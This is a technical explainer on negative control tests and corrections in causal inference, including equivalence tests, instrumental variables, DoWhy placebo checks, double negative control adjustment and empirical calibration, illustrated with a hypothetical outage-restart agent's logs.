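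### Equivalence tests

Hartman and Hidalgo propose reversing the burden of proof with an equivalence test. The analyst starts by assuming there is a difference large enough to matter and has to produce evidence against it. In an ordinary test, the analyst assumes there is no difference until the data show otherwise.

The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be harmless. In the simplest version, the analyst then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the true difference is below the upper limit and one for whether it is above the lower limit. The analysis passes if both are significant at the 5% level. This is effectively the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

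Suppose the developers at the coin-tossing company would accept a bias of up to 4 minutes. With the original control, this corresponds to a margin of 2 errors in either direction. If they observe a difference of 0.3 errors with 500 outages in each group, the 90% interval runs from about −1.3 to 1.9, so the analysis passes.

With 100 outages in each group, the interval would extend 3.5 errors either side of the estimate, so no result could pass. Hartman and Hidalgo recommend another version with more power in small samples, but a sound analysis would still pass it only about 8% of the time, compared with 95% for an ordinary test. Having less data makes an equivalence test harder to pass, whereas a faulty analysis becomes more likely to pass an ordinary test.

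Equivalence tests can require a lot of data. With 500 outages in each group, the simple version would pass a sound analysis only 36% of the time. About 1,000 in each group would raise this to roughly 80%. With the weaker control, a bias of 4 minutes corresponds to a difference of only 0.2 errors, so the developers would need nearly 100,000 outages in each group.

The margin is hard to choose. Campbell and Gustafson (2018) note in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that a small margin greatly reduces power, while a large one makes a pass meaningless. An analyst who sets the margin after seeing the data may also bias the result. In the restart example, we can convert errors into minutes because we know how severity affects both. Real developers could not do this conversion because their logs omit severity.

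Hartman and Hidalgo prefer a margin based on knowledge of the subject, but they suggest two alternatives. The first sets the margin equal to the main effect, measured in standard deviations. The false saving of 24 minutes is 1.5 standard deviations of duration, which corresponds to a margin of 22.5 errors, so even the original difference of 12 would count as harmless. The second sets the margin at 0.36 standard deviations of the control, or 5.4 errors. The difference of 12 would fail this test, but the weaker control's difference of 1.2 would pass almost every time, even though the bias is still 24 minutes. Hartman and Hidalgo warn that neither choice guarantees a limit on the bias.

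They therefore recommend reporting the smallest margin that the data support, which they call the equivalence confidence interval. For the observed difference of 0.3, that margin would be about 1.9 errors in either direction. Readers can then judge whether a difference that large would matter.

Eggers and colleagues consider equivalence tests a reasonable response to the habit of treating any pass as reassuring. But they argue that we learn little from an imprecise test, whether it is a standard test or an equivalence test, and that equivalence tests would give researchers a new incentive to adjust their analysis until they found equivalence.

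### Several controls with the same weakness

According to the formula, several independent tests can provide very strong evidence. With 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, four passes multiply the odds by 509. Three passes and one failure multiply them by 6.7, and two passes and two failures divide them by 11.

Real controls are seldom independent. Suppose the restart agent's developers use four controls from the same monitoring system, such as early errors and slow requests, but the engineers may judge severity from customers' phone calls. Say there is a 20% chance that the monitoring data do not reflect what customers report. In that case, each of the four controls will pass 95% of the time even if the main analysis is confounded. Otherwise, each has 80% power.

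If the analysis is confounded, the probability that all four controls pass is:

0.2 × 0.95⁴ + 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.164

If it is sound, the probability is 0.95⁴ = 0.815. Four passes therefore multiply the odds by about 5, not 509. One pass would have multiplied them by 2.7. Further controls from the same system could never raise the multiplier above 5, because there would still be a 20% chance that they are all useless. A single control based on the phone calls would provide more evidence than another ten from the monitoring system.

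Failures can share a cause too. Even at the coin-tossing company, chance could put more of the severe outages in one group, and every control that depends on severity would tend to fail together. Using many controls also makes a few false alarms likely, which is a particular problem for repeated monitoring.

Bots and colleagues consider it unclear whether several controls are better than one, or how to summarize their results. Averaging the results can hide bias, since controls biased in opposite directions may average to zero. Bots and colleagues also mention ranking the controls beforehand by how well each is likely to meet the assumptions, and giving the most trustworthy ones more weight.

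### How researchers use and report the tests

Published studies often omit the information needed to judge a test's power. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls in pharmacoepidemiology, the study of how drugs affect populations. Only about eight of the papers (4.3%) explained why the control should share the bias structure of the main analysis, and 43.5% did not specify which type of bias the control was meant to address. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a fault would have made the test more likely to fail.

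Researchers also tend to treat non-significant results as evidence of no effect. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, re-examined 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from leading economics journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates behind them failed even lenient equivalence tests. The claims were not limited to placebo tests, but treating a passed placebo test as evidence of no effect relies on the same inference.

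Published tests are also a selective sample. Dreber and colleagues collected placebo tests from 377 papers in 11 leading economics journals between 2009 and 2021. They included only tests in which the researchers expected no effect and would have taken a null result as support for their method. If every true effect were zero and researchers reported every test, about 5% would be significant by chance, half of them in the same direction as the main result.

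| | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Significant, same direction as the main result | 2.5% | 1.29% |
| Significant, opposite direction | 2.5% | 1.82% |
| All significant tests | 5% | 3.10% |

The shortfalls in the first and last rows are too large to be chance, but the shortfall in the middle row could be. Some of the studies must have had real faults, which should have pushed the figures above 5%, so the amount of missing evidence is probably larger than these shortfalls suggest. At least 98.9% of the papers concluded that their placebo tests supported the research design. Dreber and colleagues could not tell whether researchers left out failed tests or journals rejected the papers that reported them. They counted each paper as one observation because its tests, typically eight, were not independent.

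Selective reporting can make a pass almost worthless. Suppose an analyst tries three independent controls, each with 80% power, and reports only one that passed. A sound analysis will almost always produce at least one pass, but a confounded one will also do so 49% of the time. The reported pass therefore multiplies the odds that the analysis is sound by about 2 instead of 4.75. If the analyst chose from ten controls, the factor would be 1.12, the same as for a single test with 15% power.

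Eggers and colleagues recommend registering placebo tests in advance. Dreber and colleagues agree, but add that this is hard to enforce when the data already exist, because nobody can verify that the researchers hadn't looked at them first. An agent's developers have a similar incentive to report passes, since a passed test helps to justify deploying the agent. But they will keep logging new outages, so they could publish the controls, the margin and the number of cases first, and then test the agent only on outages that occur afterwards.

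## Which broken assumptions does a test catch, and which does it miss?

With unlimited data, tests would no longer fail by chance, and even a weak control would reveal its true difference. A test could still mislead, because the control and the main effect may not share a bias structure. Small changes to the restart example can make a faulty model pass or a sound one fail.

### How a faulty model passes

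A test misses any confounder that does not reach the control. Suppose that the engineers' seniority guides restarts, and severity does not. Senior engineers handle half of the outages, restart in 80% of them, and end them in 30 minutes on average because they find the underlying fault sooner. Junior engineers restart in 20% of theirs and take 50 minutes. Restarting itself does nothing:

Restart ← Seniority → Duration ← Severity → Early errors

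Restarted outages last 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34 minutes on average and the others last 46, so the agent wrongly learns that restarting saves 12 minutes. Both groups average 20 early errors, because those errors occurred before any engineer responded. The test therefore passes no matter how many outages the logs contain. A control that depends on seniority, such as how quickly someone acknowledged the alarm, could reveal the problem.

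Two biases can also cancel in the control but not in the main effect. At the original company, severity produces a false saving of 24 minutes and leaves restarted outages with 12 fewer early errors on average. Suppose engineers there also restart more often in busy hours, so that 65% of restarted outages and 35% of the others happen then. Heavy traffic adds 40 early errors to an outage but does not change how long it lasts. This raises the restarted group's average by 0.3 × 40 = 12 errors relative to the other group, which exactly offsets the difference due to severity. The test therefore passes even though the false saving is still 24 minutes.

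Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that partly opposing biases can also leave a control estimate near zero. In this case the developers could find the fault by comparing outages at the same time of day, because restarted outages would have about 13 fewer errors than the others.

A negative control cannot detect an error that shrinks every effect towards zero, because the control's true effect is already zero. Suppose a faulty script at the coin-tossing company, where restarts really save 24 minutes, logs the wrong decision for a random quarter of outages. Outages logged as restarted then average 0.75 × 28 + 0.25 × 52 = 34 minutes, and the others average 46. The agent estimates a saving of 12 minutes, half the true figure, but early errors still average 20 in both groups, so the test misses the fault.

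Bots and colleagues suggest that positive controls, which are effects known to exist, may work better for errors of this kind. For example, a restart always resets the service's uptime counter, so if only 75% of the logged restarts coincide with a reset, the logs must be wrong.

### How a sound model fails

A test can fail because the action affects the control. Suppose the developers at the coin-tossing company use errors in a second service as their control, believing the two services are independent. But a restart diverts traffic to the second service, which then averages 8 errors instead of 5. The test fails even though the 24-minute saving is real.

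Danieli, Nevo and colleagues describe a similar case from air pollution research in *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (2026). Several studies used hospital admissions for non-respiratory illness as a control, assuming that polluted air would not affect them. Guidetti, Pereda and Severnini found that it does. Pollution sends more people to hospital with breathing problems, and the resulting congestion raises admissions for other conditions too.

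A sound model can also fail when a hidden factor influences the action and the control but not the outcome. Imagine a third company, where restarts save 24 minutes and severity plays no part in the decision. Its engineers prefer to restart in quiet hours, when fewer customers will notice, so only 35% of restarted outages happen in busy hours, compared with 65% of the others:

Early errors ← Traffic → Restart → Duration

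If heavy traffic again adds 40 errors, restarted outages average 12 fewer early errors than the others. The original company's logs show the same 12-error difference and 24-minute saving, but there the saving is false. The third company's developers could avoid the false alarm by adjusting for the time of day, though the main analysis does not need that adjustment.

### Selection and functional form

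Negative controls can reveal faults other than confounding, as long as the same fault affects the control. One such fault is selection, where the records omit some cases in a way that distorts the comparison. Suppose a coin toss decides every restart and restarts do nothing, but nobody files a report on a minor outage that ended without one. The logs then contain both minor and severe outages with a restart, averaging 40 minutes, but only severe outages without one, averaging 60. The agent wrongly learns that a restart saves 20 minutes. Early errors average 20 in the restarted outages and 30 in the others, so the agent's model fails the test, as it should.

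A model can also assume the wrong functional form, meaning the shape of the relationship between variables. Suppose that the only confounder is the number of failed servers, which the logs record:

| Failed servers | Share of outages | Duration | Early errors | Share restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 10 minutes | 5 | 20% |
| Two | 50% | 30 minutes | 10 | 80% |
| Three | 25% | 90 minutes | 35 | 20% |

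Restarts again have no effect, but a model that adjusts for the number of failed servers with a straight line still predicts that they save 12 minutes. The adjustment changes nothing because outages with and without a restart both average two failed servers. Restarted outages also appear to have 6 fewer early errors after the same adjustment, so the model fails the test. A model that learns a separate average for each number of failed servers predicts correctly and passes.

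The test works here because early errors also follow a curve. If they rose evenly from 10 to 20 to 30, the straight-line model would pass the test and still show a false saving.

### Detection bias

An action can also change how people or instruments record the outcome. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, analyse a medical version of this problem. Detection bias arises when knowing who received a treatment leads to systematic differences in how outcomes come to light:

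Treatment → True outcome → Recorded outcome

Treatment → Detection → Recorded outcome

The second path can produce an apparent effect even if the treatment does nothing. Randomization does not block it, because the treatment changes detection. Núñez and Matthews give the example of a trial that randomly assigned people to wear surgical masks in public and then asked them about respiratory symptoms. People who felt protected by a mask may have been less likely to blame a vague symptom on an infection. The largest benefit appeared among those who already believed masks work.

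A control reveals detection bias only if it is detected in much the same way as the outcome. One study found more diabetes among people who started taking statins. Extra appointments to monitor the drug could have led to more screening for diabetes. The researchers used peptic ulcers as a control. Doctors usually find ulcers because the patient has symptoms, but they often find diabetes by screening people who feel well. Núñez and Matthews therefore consider ulcers a suitable control for diabetes with symptoms but only a partial one for diabetes in general.

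Another study examined patients with high blood potassium who either stopped or continued a drug that raises it. Those who continued probably had more blood tests, which would have detected more recurrences. The control was bone fractures, for which people usually go to hospital whether or not anyone is monitoring them. Passing the test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether there was detection bias. Núñez and Matthews suggest using another laboratory result instead, such as cholesterol, if the drug does not affect it.

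For the restart agent, suppose that a restart clears the alarm, so the logging system records the outage as ending 10 minutes too early. Early errors cannot reveal this fault, because the system recorded them before the restart. Outages at an outside supplier could reveal it. A restart cannot end them, but it may clear the same alarm, which would make them appear 10 minutes shorter too.

A failed test does not show which assumption broke. If people who started statins had more recorded ulcers, the reason might be that they saw doctors more often (detection bias) or that they were less healthy to begin with (confounding). Núñez and Matthews say that researchers can attribute such a result to detection bias only if it is the main bias they suspect. A randomized trial makes the cause easier to identify, because comparing the groups as assigned rules out confounding.

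A difference in early errors could mean that severity guided the restarts, that traffic did, or that some outages are missing from the logs. Each problem needs a different fix. Using controls with different weaknesses can narrow the possibilities. For example, if the early-error test passes and the supplier-outage test fails, the alarm is a likely cause.

### Instrumental variables

When researchers cannot measure a confounder, they sometimes look for an instrumental variable, or instrument. This is something that changes how often the action occurs, affects the outcome only through the action, and has no causes in common with the outcome. Suppose that a rota assigns outages to two teams regardless of severity, and that each restart saves 24 minutes. One team restarts in 80% of its outages and the other in 20%, and both prefer to restart in minor ones:

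Team → Restart → Duration

Restart ← Severity → Duration

Comparing restarted outages with the others would overstate the saving. But the two teams handle the same mix of outages, and their average durations differ by 14.4 minutes. Dividing 14.4 by 0.6, the difference in their restart rates, gives the correct saving of 24 minutes.

The design fails if the instrument has another connection to the outcome, for example if the rota sends easier outages to one team. A control outcome can test for this. Martin and Yurukoglu studied whether watching Fox News raises the Republican vote, using the channel's position in the cable line-up as the instrument because lower-numbered channels attract more viewers. Cable companies might have given Fox a lower number in conservative areas, but its position was not significantly related to the Republican vote in 1996, well before the 2008 election they studied.

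Researchers also use negative control instruments, which resemble the real instrument but do not change the treatment. Nunn and Qian used US wheat production as an instrument to study whether American food aid causes conflict. As controls, they used crops that the US does not send as aid, such as oranges and grapes. If weather affected conflict other than through aid, production of these crops might also be related to conflict.

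Danieli and colleagues show that the usual version of this test will reject even valid designs if the sample is large enough. Wheat and grapes often do well in the same weather, so if wheat affects conflict through aid, grapes will also be associated with conflict unless the analyst holds wheat production fixed. In Nunn and Qian's data, grape production was significantly related to conflict when Danieli and colleagues ignored wheat (p = 0.007), but not when they held it fixed (p = 0.123).

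A survey of 140 highly cited papers that used instruments, from five leading economics journals, found that about half included some kind of falsification test. Of the papers with a negative control instrument, only about a quarter held the real instrument fixed.

In the restart example, this means comparing outages handled by the same team. Holding the restart fixed, as with an ordinary negative control exposure, would let severity bias the comparison again. A restart by the reluctant team is stronger evidence of a minor outage than a restart by the other team, so the teams' restarted outages would differ in severity.

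Assuming the wrong functional form can cause further false failures. Most of these studies and their tests use linear formulas. When the control is an outcome, the test partly checks whether the instrument has a linear relationship with the adjustment variables. The standard method requires this, so a failure is useful to know about. When the control is an instrument, the test also assumes that the outcome has a linear relationship with the real instrument and the adjustment variables, which the main analysis does not require. Even a randomly assigned instrument can therefore fail the test if its effect is nonlinear.

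Danieli and colleagues propose that researchers first name the specific threat, then look for variables that would reflect it. They recommend using more controls, testing with flexible curves where the linear assumption is unnecessary, and investigating the cause of any failure. The table shows p-values from their tests of two published studies.

| | One control, linear test | All controls, linear test | All controls, flexible test |
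|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports and US jobs | 0.593 | below 0.001 | 1.000 |
| School quality and test scores | 0.686 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

In the imports study, the flexible test had only 722 observations for 52 controls, so passing it means little. In the schools study, Danieli and colleagues traced the failure to one control, the quality of each pupil's neighbourhood school. The instrument depended on both this quality and a school admissions lottery, and the original analysis had not adjusted for school quality. Using the lottery result alone as the instrument solved the problem.

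Danieli and colleagues' point about functional form also applies to agents that use flexible learned models, though they do not discuss AI. A neural network could learn that outages with one, two and three failed servers last 10, 30 and 90 minutes, and so correctly predict that restarts do nothing. A developer who tested the logs with a straight-line regression would find the 6-error difference and might wrongly blame the network. A better test would be to train the same kind of network to predict early errors and test that network. This could also catch a network that smooths the data too heavily to learn the curve.

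### Replacing the action with random noise

Some software offers a "placebo" check that looks like a negative control exposure but cannot detect hidden confounding. *DoWhy* (Sharma and Kiciman, 2020) describes an open-source library for causal analysis that includes one. The program replaces the action with an independent random variable and repeats the analysis. The estimated effect should then fall to zero.

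Shuffling the restarts among the 1,000 outages in the original logs has the same effect. It leaves about 250 minor and 250 severe outages in each group, and both groups average 40 minutes. The shuffled action shows no effect, as the check requires, but the agent's estimate is still wrong by 24 minutes. Severity influenced the real restarts, and it has no influence on the shuffled ones:

Shuffled restart &nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp; Severity → Duration

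Shuffling therefore removes the bias that a negative control test has to reproduce. In Eggers and colleagues' terms, the control's bias is zero whatever the bias in the main analysis. The check would also pass at the coin-tossing company, so it cannot distinguish the two companies. The "routine" label can distinguish them because severity influences which outages receive it.

DoWhy's "dummy outcome" check, which replaces the outcome with noise, has the same limitation. Another check adds a random variable as if it were a confounder. The estimate should not change, but a stable estimate gives no evidence about whether a real confounder influences both the action and the outcome.

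These checks can still catch programming errors and other faults in the calculation. Sharma and Kiciman describe the placebo check more broadly, as an attempt to refute the full analysis, including its causal assumptions. The library's documentation, PyWhy's *Refuting Effect Estimates*, says only that a failed check indicates a problem with the estimator, and it lists hidden confounding separately, under sensitivity analysis. The documentation also calls the placebo check a negative control, so readers could confuse it with the epidemiologists' test.

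*Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva et al., 2026) draws too strong a conclusion from such a check. The paper estimates how different prompts affect the code that GPT-3 writes, then shuffles the prompts, finds almost no effect, and takes this to mean that "the estimation is valid". For one pair of prompts, the estimates ranged from 0.004 to 0.14 depending on the method, but after shuffling, every method gave an estimate within 0.001 of zero. The smallest and largest original estimates therefore both passed the check, although they can hardly both be right.

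Eggers and colleagues criticize a common test in political science for a similar reason. Some studies compare cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as the vote share needed to win an election, and repeat the comparison at arbitrary cutoffs where nothing happens. Suppose a script restarts a service whenever free memory falls below 10%, and a specialist gets an alert at the same threshold. Comparing outages just above and below 10% would attribute the specialist's effect to the restart. Repeating the comparison at 30% would find no effect, because no specialist gets an alert there. Fake cutoffs can show how often the method finds effects that do not exist, but not whether something else changes at the real cutoff.

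### The dispute over sensitivity and specificity

Penning de Vries and Groenwold argue that negative controls may lack sensitivity (detecting a bias that is present) and specificity (passing when that bias is absent). Even if the control and the outcome share every confounder, those confounders may affect them in different proportions. A failure may also reflect selection or measurement error instead of confounding. They conclude that routine use of negative controls may not strengthen the evidence unless researchers can safely rely on the assumptions or know how much violations would matter. They advise judging each case separately and acknowledge that other methods for observational data also rest on assumptions that may fail.

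Bots and colleagues, who include Groenwold, agree that nobody can verify the shared bias structure, so they recommend treating a test as one piece of evidence among others. A pass supports a causal interpretation more strongly if other checks give consistent results, and less strongly if the control may have missed an important confounder. They also urge caution about failures, because a flawed control could lead researchers to abandon useful data. Anyone who rejects a data source because of a failed test should publish the assessment so that others can examine it.

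The two papers are compatible because evidence can be useful without being proof. How useful a test is depends on the control, which is why the critics want each case judged separately. Agreement between checks means little if they share a weakness, as early errors and slow requests do at the company where seniority guides restarts.

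## Can negative controls measure and correct the error as well as reveal it?

A failed test shows the restart agent's developers that the estimated 24-minute saving is biased, but not how much of it is real. Several methods use negative controls to estimate or remove the bias. Unlike a test, these methods need a way to convert the bias in the control into the bias in the main effect.

### Subtracting a multiple of the control's effect

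The simplest correction is:

corrected effect = main estimate − m × control estimate

The multiple m is the bias in the main effect divided by the bias in the control. In the restart example, m is 2 minutes per early error. The corrected effect is −24 − 2 × (−12) = 0 minutes, which matches the true effect.

The developers don't know m, and the answer depends entirely on it:

| Assumed multiple (minutes per error) | Corrected effect of a restart |
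|---|---|
| 0 | −24 minutes |
| 1 | −12 minutes |
| 2 | 0 minutes |
| 3 | +12 minutes |

*A Confounding Bridge Approach for Double Negative Control Inference on Causal Effects* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2018) shows that a single control outcome may not be enough to determine whether an effect is positive or negative, even if every relationship is linear and the analyst knows the confounder's distribution. The analyst can calculate the effect if they also know the ratio of the confounder's effect on the main outcome to its effect on the control outcome.

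Economists often use difference-in-differences, which sets m to 1. The control is an earlier value of the outcome, so both have the same units. Suppose a shop sells $3,000 more in discount weeks than in other weeks, but was already selling $2,000 more in the week before each discount. The estimated effect of the discount is the remaining $1,000. This is correct if the gap would have stayed at $2,000 without the discount, an assumption called parallel trends. If rising demand would have widened the gap to $3,000 anyway, the right multiple is 1.5 and the discount had no effect.

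*Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes* (Rohde and Hazlett, 2024) recommends reporting the corrected effect over a range of multiples. The analyst can argue for a plausible range and see what effects it implies, or find the multiple at which the conclusion changes and ask whether it is plausible. The restart agent's developers would report that the saving disappears when m is 2 minutes per error. Even if they could defend only that m is positive, they would still learn that the true saving is less than 24 minutes.

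The method also allows for a control that the action affects slightly:

corrected effect = main estimate − m × (control estimate − true effect on the control)

For example, restarts at the coin-tossing company caused 3 extra errors in a second service. If the developers know that the restarts caused this increase, they make no correction and keep the correct saving of 24 minutes. If they treat the increase as bias and assume a multiple of 2, they get 30 minutes.

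Minutes and errors are hard to compare, so Rohde and Hazlett also express the ratio of biases in standard deviations and call it k. Within each action group, the standard deviation is 16 minutes for durations and 15 for early errors. Assuming equal confounding on this scale (k = 1) gives a corrected effect of −24 + 12 × 16/15 = −11.2 minutes. This leaves nearly half of the false saving, although "equal confounding" sounds like a neutral assumption, because the correct k is about 1.9.

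Rohde and Hazlett illustrate the method with 5,000 simulated adults. Exercise lowers the risk of heart disease by 10 percentage points, but an unrecorded measure of social and economic status makes exercise appear to raise the risk by 17. The negative control exposure is taking vitamins, which has no effect. Assuming equal confounding in standard deviations (k = 1) changes the estimate to −2 points. The true k is 1.45, because status influences exercise more than it influences vitamin use. If an analyst argued that k was between 1 and 2, the estimates would run from about −2 to −21 points. That range has the right sign and includes the true effect, but it is too wide to estimate the size of the benefit precisely.

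They also applied the method to real data from a job training programme that an experiment had evaluated. Under assumptions they considered reasonable, an analyst with only the observational data would have produced a range that included the experimental result. This is encouraging, but they already knew that result when they judged which assumptions were reasonable.

### Finding the multiple with a second control

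The developers don't have to guess the multiple if they have both a negative control exposure and a negative control outcome. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen call this method double negative control adjustment. It is a form of proximal causal inference, which uses recorded variables as proxies for a hidden confounder.

In the restart example, the second control is the "routine" label, which support staff attach mostly to minor outages. It affects neither durations nor early errors. If two sets of outages received the same action but differ in the label, any difference in their averages must come from severity:

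| | Average duration | Average early errors |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted, labelled | 21.1 minutes | 10.5 |
| Restarted, not labelled | 47.7 minutes | 23.8 |
| Not restarted, labelled | 32.3 minutes | 16.2 |
| Not restarted, not labelled | 58.9 minutes | 29.5 |

In both the restarted group and the group without a restart, outages without the label last 26.6 minutes longer and have 13.3 more early errors than outages with it. Duration therefore rises by 2 minutes per early error, and the corrected effect is −24 − 2 × (−12) = 0. The developers can calculate this without any record of severity.

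The method can also recover a real effect. Suppose severity guides restarts as before, but each restart saves 5 minutes. The raw estimate is then −29 minutes, the label still gives a multiple of 2, and the corrected effect is −29 + 24 = −5 minutes.

One multiple is not enough if restarts help some outages more than others. The general method replaces it with a confounding bridge function, b, which converts the control outcome into a stand-in for the main outcome. With N for the number of early errors, U for the confounder and E for an average, the function must satisfy:

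E[Y | U, A = a] = E[b(N, a) | U, A = a]

This means the stand-in has, for each action, the same average as the real outcome at every level of the confounder. In the original example, b(N, a) = 2N for both actions, because at both levels of severity the average duration in minutes is twice the average number of early errors.

The analyst can't check this equation directly because U is hidden. But among outages with the same action, the label is related to duration and errors only through severity. The same function must therefore satisfy an equation that contains only recorded variables:

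E[Y | Label, A = a] = E[b(N, a) | Label, A = a]

Suppose that restarts shorten severe outages by 10 minutes and have no effect on minor ones. The raw comparison gives a saving of 26 minutes. If the analyst assumes that the bridge function is a straight line, the estimation has three steps:

1. Fit a bridge function within each action group, using the differences between labelled and unlabelled outages. Duration rises by 1.5 minutes per error with a restart and by 2 without one. The functions are 5 + 1.5N and 2N.
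2. Apply both functions to the early errors of all 1,000 outages, which average 20. The predicted averages are 35 minutes if every outage gets a restart and 40 if none does.
3. Subtract one average from the other. The saving is 5 minutes, which is correct because half of the outages are severe.

The recorded data must determine a single bridge function. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen ensure this with a condition called completeness, which requires the label to carry enough information about the confounder that no two functions fit equally well. If the confounder has two levels, completeness holds when the label and the early errors are related within each action group. If severity had three levels, a two-valued label could not distinguish all possible curves, but it could still determine a straight line.

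For categorical variables, Penning de Vries and Groenwold require the confounder to have no more categories than either control. Analysts can combine several controls to get more categories, but each control must then meet the assumptions.

Even when the condition holds, a weak label makes the correction imprecise. With 1,000 outages, the margin of error is about 2 minutes either way for the raw estimate and about 4.5 minutes for the corrected one. If staff labelled 60% of minor outages and 40% of severe ones, instead of 90% and 10%, the corrected estimate's margin would grow to roughly 15 minutes. It would still be centred on the right answer, but would be too imprecise to be of much use.

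The method can also make use of an invalid instrumental variable. A rota that sends easier outages to one team is not a valid instrument, but it can still serve as a negative control exposure if the team affects durations and early errors only through the restart, or not at all. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that, in their linear setting, the corrected estimate approaches the true effect as the sample grows if either the bridge function is correct or the instrument is valid.

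In real data on air pollution and deaths, a standard analysis found that fine particles significantly raised short-term mortality, and the method's correction moved the estimate towards zero. This suggests confounding, but nobody knows the true effect, so the study can't show how accurate the correction was.

A correction can also make an estimate worse. At the company where engineers prefer to restart in quiet hours, restarts really save 24 minutes, and traffic causes the difference of 12 early errors. Suppose that severity affects durations and errors there as it does at the original company, and that staff label outages by severity. The multiple estimated from the labels is then 2, and the correction removes the real saving: −24 − 2 × (−12) = 0. Where seniority guides restarts, early errors do not differ, so the correction leaves the false saving of 12 minutes unchanged.

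Penning de Vries and Groenwold simulated violations of the assumptions and found that the method sometimes produced considerably more bias than ignoring the confounder. They chose the parameters arbitrarily, so the simulations don't measure how often this happens. They also cite a study by Vlassis and colleagues in which the uncorrected estimate was consistently less biased than the corrected one.

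### Control outcome calibration and measurement error

Tchetgen Tchetgen also proposed the control outcome calibration approach, which needs only a control outcome. Penning de Vries and Groenwold explain that it uses the outcome each case would have had without the action as a stand-in for the confounder. The analyst guesses the action's effect and subtracts it from the outcomes of the cases that received the action. If the guess is right, the action and the control outcome should be unrelated among cases with the same adjusted outcome.

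This works in the original restart example. A guess of zero leaves the durations unchanged. With or without a restart, 20-minute outages average 10 early errors and 60-minute outages average 30, so the estimate is zero. A guess of −24 would change the durations of restarted outages to 44 and 84 minutes. Those outages would then have fewer early errors than other outages of similar adjusted length, so the developers would reject that guess.

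The usual version assumes that the action has the same effect in every case and that the outcome without the action captures everything that links the action to the control. In the example, duration meets the second assumption only because severity determines it exactly.

Suppose the logged durations contain random error with a standard deviation of 8 minutes. The raw estimate is still −24 minutes on average. But duration now indicates severity less reliably, so the regression version of the method gives +6 minutes, as if restarts lengthened outages. With a standard deviation of 16 minutes, it gives +24 minutes, which is as far from the truth as the raw estimate. Ordinary variation in duration that is unrelated to severity or restarts causes the same problem.

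Measurement error in the control or in the real exposure can also make corrections based on negative control exposures unreliable, according to a simulation study cited by Bots and colleagues. Suppose the developers use the label alone. Among outages with the same label, a restart appears to save 11.2 minutes. Among outages with the same action, the label appears to save 26.6 minutes. Subtracting 0.42 times the label's apparent effect from the restart's gives the correct answer of zero.

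Now suppose that a quarter of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. The apparent savings become 21.4 minutes for a restart and 10.9 for the label, and correcting with the same multiple leaves a false saving of about 17 minutes. The double negative control method would still work, because wrong labels shrink the differences in duration and in early errors by the same proportion. Their ratio is still 2, although the estimate becomes less precise.

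### Calibrating against dozens of controls

Empirical calibration uses many negative controls to estimate how wrong an analysis tends to be, without identifying a particular confounder. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, developed it after repeating published studies of drug side effects. In one of these, people who took the antidepressant sertraline had 2.2 times the odds of bleeding in the upper digestive tract (p < 0.001). The researchers then ran the same analyses on drugs that no label, reference book or published study linked to the outcome:

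| Study design | Outcome | Usable negative controls | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing people who took different drugs | Acute liver injury | 34 | 17 (50%) |
| Comparing people with and without the outcome | Digestive bleeding | 46 | 33 (72%) |
| Comparing the same people at different times | Digestive bleeding | 46 | 33 (72%) |

Only about 5% of the control drugs should have had significant results. Many had odds ratios at least as high as sertraline's, so the sertraline result was much less remarkable than its p-value implied.

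The method treats the systematic error of each analysis as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The analyst estimates both from the controls, after allowing for each one's sampling error. A new estimate y with standard error s then gets the score:

z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

An ordinary test sets μ and σ to zero. Suppose the restart agent's developers find 40 harmless actions whose apparent effects on duration have a mean (μ) of −10 minutes and a standard deviation (σ) of 8, after allowing for sampling error. The estimate for restarting is −24 minutes with a standard error (s) of 1, so an ordinary test gives a score of −24. The calibrated score is −14 / √65 = −1.7, with a p-value of about 0.08. The saving is no longer significant, and data from more outages would hardly help, because it would reduce s but not σ.

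Calibration reduced the share of significant negative controls to about 5%. Schuemie and colleagues also applied it to published estimates under various assumptions about bias, and concluded that at least 54% of the findings with p < 0.05 would no longer be significant. That figure depends on how well the assumed biases represent those in other studies.

In 2018 the group extended the method to confidence intervals, so that it could also adjust the size of an estimate. Negative controls measure the error only when the true effect is zero. The researchers therefore created synthetic positive controls by adding cases to negative control outcomes, for instance to double the risk. *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals*, a guide from the health data research network OHDSI, also lets researchers simply assume how systematic error changes with the true effect, for example that it stays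 the same.

In *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016), Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that calibration depends on estimating the distribution of bias correctly. The controls might be heavily biased when the main analysis is not, or the reverse. For example, doctors may choose patients for a new drug differently from patients for the older drugs that serve as controls. In one of the paper's simulations, the controls had an average odds ratio of 3 while the main analyses had little bias. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen also warned that calibration can make real effects much harder to detect.

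In *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2016) replied that no sensible researcher would continue with a method that gave such results for every control. Real controls also vary much more than the simulated ones. When they calibrated each control using only the others, about 5% were significant, even though the controls were as different as ingrown nails and obsessive compulsive disorder. They acknowledged that this does not prove the main analysis resembles the controls.

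They agreed that calibration makes real effects harder to detect, but attributed this to bias in the analysis being calibrated. In an unadjusted comparison of two painkillers, no estimate between 0.6 and 2.1 could have been significant after calibration, however large the sample. Matching patients on their recorded characteristics left little bias, so calibration made little difference.

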